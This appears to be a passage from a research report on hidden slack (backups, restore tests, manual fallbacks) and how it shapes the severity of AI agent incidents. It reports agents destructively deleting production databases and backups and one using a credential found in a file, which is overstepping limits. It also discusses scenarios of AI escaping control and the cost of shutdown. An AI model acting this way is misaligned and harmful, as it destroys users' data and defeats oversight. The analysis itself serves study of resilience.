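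*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) calls one version of this ability anchor-absence resilience. A system has it if it can continue safely, run at a reduced level or wait in a controlled state while the person responsible is temporarily away. The paper argues that extensive automation alone does not create this ability.

Drills can test only a small share of the combinations of failures that cause what Perrow calls normal accidents. A service that depends on 20 resources can lose any one of them in 20 ways, any two in 190 and any three in 1,140. At one drill a week, testing every single loss would take about five months, every pair almost four years and every group of three about 22 years.

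Many chaos tools also imitate symptoms without creating a defect. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) notes that when a tool drops network traffic, the only repair is to stop the tool. Such a test shows whether a backup takes over, but not whether anyone can find a wrong setting. Some resources, such as a hospital patient's ventilator, are too dangerous to remove for a test.

### Restoring a backup before anyone needs it

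A restore test shows whether a backup works. Staff load a recent backup onto a separate machine, check its contents and time the process. GitLab's empty backup folder would have failed such a test immediately.

Frequent tests matter because backups can break silently. Suppose a backup process breaks at a random moment about once a year, and staff repair it as soon as a test fails. On average it stays broken for half the interval between tests, so

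share of time broken ≈ breakdowns per year × interval in years ÷ 2

The backup is broken about 4 percent of the time with monthly tests and about 0.1 percent of the time with nightly tests. The approximation holds as long as breakdowns are much less frequent than tests.

A test detects only the faults it checks for. A basic restore test would have passed for the Railway customer whose backups were all copies of an empty database. Staff should therefore compare the number of records and the latest date in the restored data with what they expect. A successful restore also doesn't show who could delete the backup, so they need to check permissions separately.

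### An audit of DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club, the course platform whose database an AI agent deleted in February 2026, is small enough to audit in full. The table lists its safeguards on the day before the loss, reconstructed from the account in alexeyondata, and shows which would remain if someone misused the credential the agent was about to use.

| Safeguard | Who knew of it | Could the agent destroy or bypass it? | Last tested | Left after misuse? |
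|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's review of commands | Owner | Yes, once he let it run commands | No record | No |
| AWS's nightly backups | Owner | Yes | Never fully | No |
| Files describing the servers | Owner | No, they were on his old computer | No record | Yes, but they held no student data |
| Snapshot inside AWS | AWS | No, as it turned out | No record | Yes, if AWS agreed to restore it |

Two of the four safeguards remained, but only the snapshot contained students' work, and the owner, Alexey Grigorev, did not know about it. As far as he knew, no usable copies were left. He could have worked this out from the permissions, without running a test.

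The snapshot shows the limit of such an audit. A customer can ask a vendor which internal copies exist and how long they last, but the vendor may not know or may refuse to promise anything.

### Safeguards built after the losses

Grigorev started building new safeguards while AWS was still trying to restore his data. At about 3 a.m. each night, an automatic job now creates a database from AWS's 2 a.m. backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another job counts the rows in one table to check that the database responds, then shuts it down so that he pays only for storage. The system then deletes the previous night's copy. This gives Grigorev a daily restore test and a recent spare database. The nightly job deliberately provides the slack that GitLab had only because an engineer happened to make a recent copy.

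He also made backups that are not managed by Terraform, the program the agent had used to delete everything. Some are in S3, AWS's file storage, with a setting that keeps earlier versions of deleted files. The snapshot that survived at AWS had been kept without his knowledge. He now keeps backups deliberately, so he depends less on AWS's help.

Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him. He reads each plan and runs it himself. Previously, he would glance at the agent's output, and he stopped one bad command that way but missed another. The new rule makes human review a deliberate part of the process, though it will work only as long as he keeps reading the plans.

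The same audit gives a better result for accidents. If an agent ran the deletion command again, the new deletion protection should block it, and the separate backups should survive even if the protection failed. The protection is weaker against deliberate misuse because, as Grigorev acknowledges, a command can switch it off. If one credential still controls the whole AWS account, its holder could delete every copy Grigorev manages, again leaving none. A copy in a second account, under a credential that no agent ever holds, would leave him with one.

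Railway changed its service after an agent deleted PocketOS's data. Customers now have 48 hours to undo deletions made through its API, as they already did for deletions made on its website. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also delays deleting the backups. PocketOS needed Railway's staff to recover its data, but a customer could now undo the same kind of deletion without their help. The change builds slack into the service where customers had relied on the vendor's discretion, and it gives people time to notice a mistake.

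The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday, the delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. It also doesn't help a customer who deletes the tables on a disk but keeps the disk. Railway's newer connection gives an agent only a fixed set of tools, so Abdelwahab says the agent cannot "go rogue". But that doesn't stop an agent from using a credential it finds in a file, as the agent at PocketOS did.

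### How agents could add slack

Maintaining restore tests and spare systems takes little skill but a lot of patience, which suits AI agents. Grigorev's nightly job is an ordinary script, so a company doesn't need an agent to run one, but an agent could write a suitable test for each of a company's 300 databases, update the tests when the databases change and investigate odd results. It could also keep the instructions for rebuilding a spare system up to date, so the company would pay for one only when it needed it.

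Agents can write down what only a few people know. Meta (2026) had more than 50 agents read the 4,100 files of a large data system and produce 59 short guides, including knowledge that had existed only in engineers' heads. Such guides can help in an emergency. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites Google's estimate that a good playbook cuts average repair time to about a third.

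It is less clear whether guides written by agents achieve this. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) followed a team at AWS for 17 weeks and 232 incidents. An agent gave advice on each incident. In the second half of the study, it also compared its advice with what engineers had done and suggested additions to the team's manual. The manual grew steadily, but it had already grown by 23 percent before those suggestions began. Repair times fluctuated without a clear trend, and there was no comparison group.

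Microsoft's FixItFlow writes troubleshooting guides from records of past incidents. To prevent invented instructions, it includes only commands that match an engineer's comments character for character. In *FixItFlow*, Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked 26 engineers to rate the guides. For clarity, 61.5 percent rated them well, compared with 42 percent for accuracy and 23 percent for completeness, and a wrong step in even a clear guide could make an outage worse.

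FixItFlow also needs people to keep resolving incidents, because it excludes bot comments and skips incidents with fewer than six comments from engineers. If agents resolve most incidents, it will have less to learn from unless it can safely use the agents' own records.

### Repair tests and field results

Agents have become much better at finding and fixing outages. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which the best model solved about 11 percent of failures. SREGym, a benchmark Clark and colleagues introduced in May 2026, has 90 problems in live test systems. The best agent at the time, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, both diagnosed and repaired 60.7 percent of them.

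In October, *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent from Cognition had scored 100 percent, though its chart shows that the test was SREGym-Lite, a smaller version with 21 faults. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) tested a program on the same faults that used no language-model agent and chose from a list of possible causes. It got 76.2 percent of 105 diagnoses right and took a median of 14.6 seconds. SREGym-Lite can therefore no longer distinguish between the best agents.

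Agents do much worse when faults overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults before the test removed them, and a simple rule-based script did as well as any agent. The conditions were harsh, since each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes and the agents could act only every two minutes. The models were also cheap, at less than $8 per run, so stronger models may do better.

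Agents already provide expertise while people are asleep. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning in the AWS service that connects users of the coding tool Kiro to AI models. Less than 14 minutes later, an agent had written a diagnosis, and the engineer on duty only had to decide what to do. Almost 97 percent of the agent's actions only read data, so they carried little risk.

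That agent ran on Kiro, so a complete failure of that service would presumably disable the agent just when engineers needed it, which is a common-cause failure. Anthropic has the same problem, because its engineers must repair Claude without Claude's help when it goes down. Palcuie, one of those engineers, reports in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that AI reads logs extremely well but struggles to tell a cause from a correlation.

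Cognition reports that its agent detected a worrying pattern at a customer, Reducto, well before Reducto's main alarms went off. This resembles the discovery of the xz backdoor by someone who had not been assigned to look for it, and it is some of the best evidence that agents can add slack as well as remove it. An AWS customer says its average repair time fell from 9.07 to 3.25 hours after it adopted AWS's agent.

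Microsoft's figures are larger but harder to interpret. The company says its agent handled more than 35,000 incidents in nine months and cut the time to contain faults in one service from 40.5 hours to 3 minutes. FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026) points out that Microsoft did not define "handled autonomously" or say whether the two times cover similar incidents. All these results come from software services, so any claim that agents would help as much in a power grid or a hospital is an inference.

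### Do these tests measure graceful extensibility?

David Woods uses the term graceful extensibility for a system's ability to stretch when events exceed its plans. The Brazilian hospital showed this ability when it ran out of purpose-built intensive care beds and converted a recovery room. A system without it may work perfectly up to its limit and then collapse.

Tests of known faults mostly measure whether an agent can handle problems that the designers thought of. SREGym comes closer to testing unforeseen problems because 13 of its problems involve kinds of failure that older benchmarks lacked. Claude Code solved 60.8 percent of the problems taken from those benchmarks but only 28.2 percent of the new kinds, although the size of the drop is uncertain with only 13 such problems. When a disk produced intermittent errors, for example, the agents blamed the application, and none proposed examining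 the disk. When Clark and colleagues added minor unrelated faults as distractions, Claude Code's score fell only from 52.0 to 48.7 percent.

SREGym provides evidence against Gallego's claim that generative AI cannot adapt. After a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired 22 to 62 percent of failures, sometimes by noticing that the problem persisted and trying another explanation, and sometimes by applying the usual fix for a familiar symptom without understanding the cause. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) similarly found that agents can name the right cause without doing the checks that would confirm it. Such shortcuts are less likely to work on an unfamiliar failure.

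Another way to measure slack is to increase the load until performance breaks down. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures graceful extensibility as the highest level of stress at which an agent still performs acceptably. SRE-Marathon also raises the load over time. As faults accumulated, one agent's incident reports rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per turn, but it made few additional repairs. It had reached its limit without finding another way to work.

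A better test would combine unfamiliar failures with rising load, and credit an agent for recognizing its limits and calling for help in time. The test's designers would still have to imagine the failures. Woods calls the gap between success in a simulation and success in real operations "Doyle's catch", and *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI agents.

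### The risks of writing slack down

Managers can use a list of spare resources to decide what to cut, so the foreman who kept his stockpile private had good reason to worry. The best protection is to record what each resource is for and what its loss could cost. The night engineer's $100,000 salary looks wasteful unless the list also shows that a fault could cost $2 million without the engineer. It may still be safer to leave a small private stockpile off the list, since managers can't see its cost.

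A known safety net can also encourage risk, which Sagan called overcompensation. Whether this cancels the benefit depends on how well the net works:

serious failures = errors × (1 − absorption)

If an undo feature reverses 90 percent of mistaken deletions, staff would have to make ten times as many mistakes before they were worse off than without it. If it reverses only 20 percent, a 25 percent increase in mistakes is enough. The danger is greatest when people trust a weak safeguard. Regular tests reduce this danger by showing people how much protection they have.

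### Resilience tests required by law

Slack is harder to cut when the law requires it. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Most of them must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year and practice switching to backup systems. When they restore data on their own equipment, they must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the original ones. Companies that regulators select for their importance must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, usually every three years.

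The act also turns some vendor help into designed slack. Contracts must oblige technology suppliers to help during an incident that involves their service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. A customer in Grigorev's position would then not have had to buy a support plan at midnight, though the requirement would not shorten the queue if every bank called on the same day.

Compulsory tests can become a formality, as double checks did in hospitals, and they mainly cover resources that a company has already listed. A bank could probably meet the act's requirements with its AI agents running in every exercise, but it would have to switch them off in a drill to find out whether its staff could still cope without them.

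## What hidden slack does to estimates of AI incident severity

An incident's severity depends on the initial error and on how much of the harm people stop or reverse afterwards. Anyone who estimates severity from past incidents therefore assumes the same slack will be there next time, usually without knowing what it was.

### How people estimate severity now

Most public evidence about AI incidents comes from news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known collections. Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which ones describe a distinct incident. The database held 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It held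 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

These totals are a poor measure of danger. A count can rise because journalists pay more attention, because more people use AI, or because each use does more harm. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the last two by dividing harm by exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. That ratio depends on slack but doesn't measure it separately. If agents make as many mistakes as before but fewer people catch them, harm per use rises even though the agents are no worse.

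A few entries can dominate a count of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two in the 2024 entries and between 10,014 and 110,025 in the 2025 entries, mainly because some of the 2025 entries each covered many conversations.

When researchers have no usable data, they ask experts. Mengesha and colleagues would accept an expert's range only if its upper bound is no more than 100 times its lower bound. Other experts write scenarios that trace an imagined failure to its consequences. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) expects that shutting down power and production to stop an AI system that has escaped human control would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

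Insurers typically estimate losses by multiplying the expected number of claims by their average cost, so they need data on both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, uses the AI Incident Database in its index of incidents. According to the paper, public interest in AI inflates the counts while routine incidents increasingly go unreported, and the second effect is probably much larger.

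Costs are even harder to find. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to American investors. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the comparison could not show whether the incident had cost nothing or the company had left the cost out. An incident that cost the company nothing may still have been dangerous if a supplier repaired the damage for free.

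People who work on AI risk know that these methods are weak. Mengesha and colleagues asked 44 of them how much they needed better ways to estimate severity, and 41 chose one of the top two scores on a five-point scale.

### Legal thresholds

Laws set a level of harm above which companies have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

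- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU amended the act in July 2026 but left this definition unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

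Article 73 of the act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. In 2025, the European Commission's *AI Act* consultation page listed August 2026 as the start date for this duty, but the amendments then postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply to the uses the act lists from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The reporting duty may have little practical effect before those dates.

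A separate article requires providers of general-purpose models that pose what the act calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This chapter of the act already applies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. As enacted, it defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

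- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Mengesha and colleagues note that only a handful of developers must report under the law, and that they do not have to make their reports public.

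Whether an incident crosses either threshold depends on slack. When attackers blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power by hand within six hours. If an AI system had caused the same blackout, the disruption would have been serious but probably not irreversible, because of those crews. For the dollar threshold, suppose a frontier model evades its developer's control and causes a blackout that spoils $40 million of food and medicine an hour. If crews restore power in six hours, the loss is $240 million. Without crews, the loss passes $1 billion if the blackout lasts longer than 25 hours.

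The word "irreversible" may also delay warnings. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for regulators. As long as staff keep reversing an agent's mistakes, though, a power company may have nothing to report under the infrastructure heading. It might file its first report only after the slack has run out. Some earlier cases would be reportable under other headings, such as a blackout that seriously injures someone.

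People may not know at the time whether a loss is irreversible. On April 13, 2026, a Railway customer lost a volume to a deletion command sent through the company's API. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer asked whether any internal backup survived, and a Railway employee replied that the command performs an "immediate, permanent deletion". Eleven days later, an AI agent used the same command on PocketOS's data. Anyone who relied on the employee's answer would have judged that loss irreversible too, but Railway managed to recover the data. Perhaps only PocketOS's data had a surviving copy, or perhaps Railway searched harder the second time.

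### What the records of PocketOS leave out

According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the incident caused a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The summary does not mention the recovery. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reported that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware described the data as restored "apparently in full". The omission may be due to timing, because the OECD's monitor groups related articles that appear within four days of each other, and Railway published its account five days after the deletion.

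The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) is more accurate, because its description mentions that Railway helped recover the data. But all three news articles attached to the entry have headlines about the deletion. One of them, Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), reports that PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup and faced weeks of rebuilding. That account was fair when it appeared but was soon out of date.

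The entry's classification covers the type of risk, whether a person or an AI caused it, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the system was already in use. It has no field for what limited the harm, so a researcher cannot use it to find incidents that a supplier's help made less severe.

The database's record of DataTalks.Club has the same problem. The attached article, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026), says in its headline that 2.5 years of records "were nuked in an instant". It mentions only further down that Amazon support helped restore the data within about a day.

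The OECD's entry overstates the lasting harm to PocketOS. A corrected entry would show a few days of disruption, which understates what the same command could do to a customer whose host keeps no disaster backups. A more useful record would give both the lasting harm and the harm that would have lasted if nobody had helped.

Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a hard lower bound on harm, reasoning that the true harm cannot be less than what has been recorded. PocketOS is an exception, because early reports can describe a loss as permanent when someone later reverses it.

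Their method could still be used to measure absorption. They ask analysts to put every question in the form "Among [subjects] that [are exposed to a hazard], how many [events] per [period]?" An analyst could ask two such questions about companies that let agents manage their databases:

1. How many lose a live database each year?
2. How many are still missing data a week later?

PocketOS counts under the first question but not the second. If 100 companies lost a database in a year and 20 were still missing data a week later, people would have reversed 80 percent of the losses within a week. Asking both questions every year would show whether that share was falling.

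Public sources may not contain enough detail to answer the second question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that databases mostly capture high-level information, while developers and the companies using their systems can collect much more but may not share it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is a step forward because it links each record to the mechanism by which the agent failed. It could also add a field for what limited the harm.

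### Cyera's collection of agent-caused damage

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* from the security company Cyera, tried to count the cases in which agents damaged the organizations using them. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using sources that included the AI Incident Database, the OECD, the security press and online forums. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to select and group the relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an agent did harm without an outside attacker.

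The collection is useful as a list of things that can go wrong. It includes 65 deletions, 30 disruptions of services or physical systems, 23 silent failures and 19 financial losses. In a silent failure, an agent might invent records and pass them off as real. Slack such as backups is especially limited here, because nobody restores an old copy until they know the current one is wrong. By then the backups may contain the invented records too.

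The totals are less reliable. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so. Several of their examples rest on one user's complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also repeat the disputed claim that AI tools caused two AWS outages. A month after Railway announced it had recovered PocketOS's data, they wrote that some of it was permanently lost.

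*The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series promoting the launch of Agent Guardian, Cyera's product for controlling agents, so Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem. This does not show that Cyera inflated its figures, and the OECD made a similar mistake about PocketOS without a product to sell. But Cyera's classification is based on immediate impact, so it ignores recoveries. Halamish and Tokarev also do not estimate how many agents companies were using, so their count cannot show how often agents cause damage. They believe they found only a fraction of the cases, which is plausible because companies have little reason to publicize an agent's mistakes.

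### A model of absorption

A simple model shows how much an estimate can change when slack disappears. Suppose three forms of slack act one after another, and each stops a share *a* of the errors that reach it:

severe incidents = initiating errors × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × (1 − a₃)

*a*₁ is absorption by human checks, *a*₂ is absorption by spare copies, including those a vendor restores, and *a*₃ is absorption by manual work. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these values for a real organization. The three values start at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, then fall to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The last column assumes that agents also make half as many errors as people did.

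| Errors remaining | Plentiful slack | Eroded slack | Eroded slack, half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| After human checks | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| After spare copies | 20 | 120 | 60 |
| After manual work (severe) | 10 | 84 | 42 |

In this example, the number of severe incidents quadruples even though agents make half as many errors. With the slack eroded, agents would have to cut initiating errors by 88 percent, to about 119, to bring severe incidents back down to ten.

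Each absorption falls by 0.2. When human checks absorb less, the number of errors that get past them triples, from 100 to 300. The share that gets past manual work rises from 50 to 70 percent, an increase of two-fifths. The same drop in absorption therefore causes a larger proportional increase in what gets through when the safeguard was absorbing more to begin with.

In the model, agents could also reduce the number of severe incidents. Suppose they halve the errors and maintain the backup copies well enough to raise their absorption to 0.95. Even if human checks stay at 0.7 and manual work at 0.3, only about five incidents become severe, half as many as at the start.

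Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a similar formula for expected loss:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average severity of that harm

The middle term, which corresponds to the share of errors that get past every form of slack, depends on how automated the system is. They argue that companies spend too much on making models more accurate and too little on stopping failures from doing harm. The third term also matters for slack, because manual work often shortens an outage without preventing it. The absorption model leaves this out because it counts every incident as either severe or not.

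They illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, after a faulty software update reactivated old code. They assume a 90 percent chance that a failure causes harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and calculate from the actual loss that each update had about a 98 percent chance of failing. One disaster cannot support that conclusion, because a very unlikely failure can still cause a large loss.

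The example is more useful for comparing remedies. Srivastava and Sah suppose that an emergency stop within five minutes and human approval of unusual orders would reduce the chance of harm to 15 percent, which would lower the expected loss to about $74 million. Better testing that reduced the chance of failure to 10 percent would instead lower it to $45 million. If their assumed values are right, either remedy could prevent most of the loss.

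### When one cause defeats several safeguards

Multiplying the three terms assumes that the safeguards fail independently, meaning that each stops the same share of errors whether or not the earlier ones missed them. This is often untrue, because a subtle error that gets past a careful reviewer may also go unnoticed until the backups made before it have expired.

Some causes defeat every safeguard at once. For example, an agent might have a credential that lets it skip the reviewer, delete the backups and lock staff out of the manual controls. If a share *c* of initiating errors has a cause like this, the model becomes

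severe incidents = errors × (c + (1 − c) × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × (1 − a₃))

| Share of errors that defeat every safeguard | Plentiful slack | Eroded slack | Eroded slack, half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 84 | 42 |
| 1% | 20 | 93 | 47 |
| 5% | 60 | 130 | 65 |

If the share is 5 percent throughout, halving the errors almost makes up for the lost slack, and severe incidents rise only from 60 to 65. Losing the slack matters less in this case because it helped less to begin with. But agents may also increase the share, because they often hold broad credentials. If it rises from 1 to 5 percent while slack erodes, severe incidents rise from 20 to 65, even though agents make half as many errors.

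### Do past records understate future harm?

According to the absorption model, records made while slack was plentiful will understate severity once the slack is gone. An analyst who studied the first period would find one severe incident per 100 errors. If the analyst were then told to expect 500 errors from agents, they would forecast five severe incidents, but there would be 42.

A single company might not notice the change at first. If its slack has eroded and its agents make ten errors a year, it can expect almost one severe incident a year, but it still has a 42 percent chance (0.916¹⁰) of having none in the first year.

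There is little evidence for this claim. A good test would count both the errors that slack absorbed and those it did not, in the same organization before and after it adopted agents. The closest to this is the software company that He and colleagues followed, where the share of changes that engineers reversed did not rise after human review declined. This is evidence against the claim, but only for ordinary programming mistakes.

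Cyera's figures fit the claim better. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp increase from December. But they link the increase to companies adopting coding agents, and either wider use or greater publicity would raise the count even if slack had not changed.

In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, a vendor's copy of the data, which the customer could not see, limited the disruption to one to three days and prevented a much larger permanent loss. A severity forecast based on these outcomes would be too low for customers whose vendors keep no such copy.

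Reporting can also bias severity estimates upward. Journalists are more likely to hear about a dramatic failure than one a colleague quietly fixed. In the example with plentiful slack, suppose the news covers all 10 severe incidents and 40 of the 990 errors that slack absorbed. Then 20 percent of the recorded errors would be severe, although the true share is 1 percent. A database of these reports can therefore exaggerate how dangerous the average error is today and still lead people to underestimate how many severe incidents will occur after slack erodes.

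### Do scenarios overstate harm today?

Sean Lawson, a communication researcher at the University of Utah, argued that forecasts of catastrophic cyberattacks exaggerated the harm because they underestimated the resilience of people and institutions. In the early 2010s, American officials and journalists often described attacks that would cut off power, water and banking and throw society into chaos. Lawson called these "cyber-doom" scenarios and drew on the history of blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing, in which people and institutions had usually coped better than planners expected.

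Later events mostly support his view in cases where people had to restore a service. Staff restored service in Ukraine and after the CrowdStrike update, and kept production going at Norsk Hydro, doing much of the work by hand.

Improvisation helps less with lost data than with stopped services. After the South Korean data center fire, staff could restart the government's systems but could not recreate G-Drive's files without a copy. A scenario that omits improvisation is therefore more likely to overstate the harm from a stopped service than from destroyed data.

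Lawson's evidence has the same limitation as the incident records because it also comes from societies that still had a lot of slack. Evidence that people usually coped in those societies cannot show that a company will cope after replacing the staff who would have done the work.

Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains or even collapse them. He thinks this hasn't happened before because earlier networks were less fragile. In "slow capture", one of his scenarios, people gradually become dependent on AI and lose their own skills. But he does not estimate how much drivers, pharmacists or shopkeepers would improvise, so his worst cases are open to Lawson's objection.

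The disagreement is partly about how much slack a scenario includes. A hospital that still practices with paper charts would probably suffer less harm from a system failure than a cyber-doom forecast predicts. The forecast may be closer to the truth for a hospital that has given up paper and kept no staff trained to use it. Someone writing a scenario for either hospital could ask who would take over if the system failed, what they would need, and when they last did the work by hand.

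### The cost of switching off a faulty agent

Manual work also limits harm by making it cheaper to switch a faulty agent off. A manager who suspects a fault has to weigh the damage the agent might do against the cost of running without it. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is seriously faulty, *D* the damage it would do if it kept running, and *C* the cost of stopping it. Ignoring other considerations, stopping is worthwhile when

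p > C ÷ D

Suppose a faulty scheduling agent at a freight company would cause $50 million in damage. If staff can schedule deliveries by hand, stopping the agent costs $1 million, so the manager should stop it once the chance of a serious fault passes 2 percent. If nobody can do the work by hand, stopping costs $20 million, and the manager should wait until the chance passes 40 percent. If gathering that much evidence takes eight more hours and the agent does $2 million of damage an hour, waiting adds $16 million to the damage.

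Gruetzemacher makes this argument about AI systems that escape human control. He sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

- Class 0 affects a single data center or facility at most.
- Class 1 restricts infrastructure such as networks and groups of data centers.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure widely, including power.

He proposes that governments use a response only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause. A shutdown does less damage if the country can keep people supplied with food, medicine and power, so leaders are more likely to order one when they need to. His argument is conceptual, without data, so applying it to one company's scheduling agent is a further inference.

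For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it exceeds set limits. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall quickly, and nuclear reactors have an equivalent. He writes that leaders' willingness to act does not matter here, because a circuit breaker trips without anyone's permission. But someone still has to choose the limits, and the cost of false alarms will influence that choice. If a breaker trips by mistake 12 times a year, the freight company loses $12 million with a manual fallback and $240 million without one. Without the fallback, it would probably set the breaker to trip less easily.

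Norsk Hydro's decision to shut down its network fits this argument, although there is no evidence that its manual fallback influenced it. A company could also make stopping an agent less disruptive by keeping an older version or a simple script ready to take over, but this works only if the replacement does not have the same fault.

Losing manual work can weaken the other safeguards too. In the example with plentiful slack, if manual work stops absorbing anything, severe incidents double from 10 to 20. If reviewers then become more reluctant to stop an agent they suspect, and this lowers the absorption of human checks from 0.9 to 0.8, severe incidents double again to 40.
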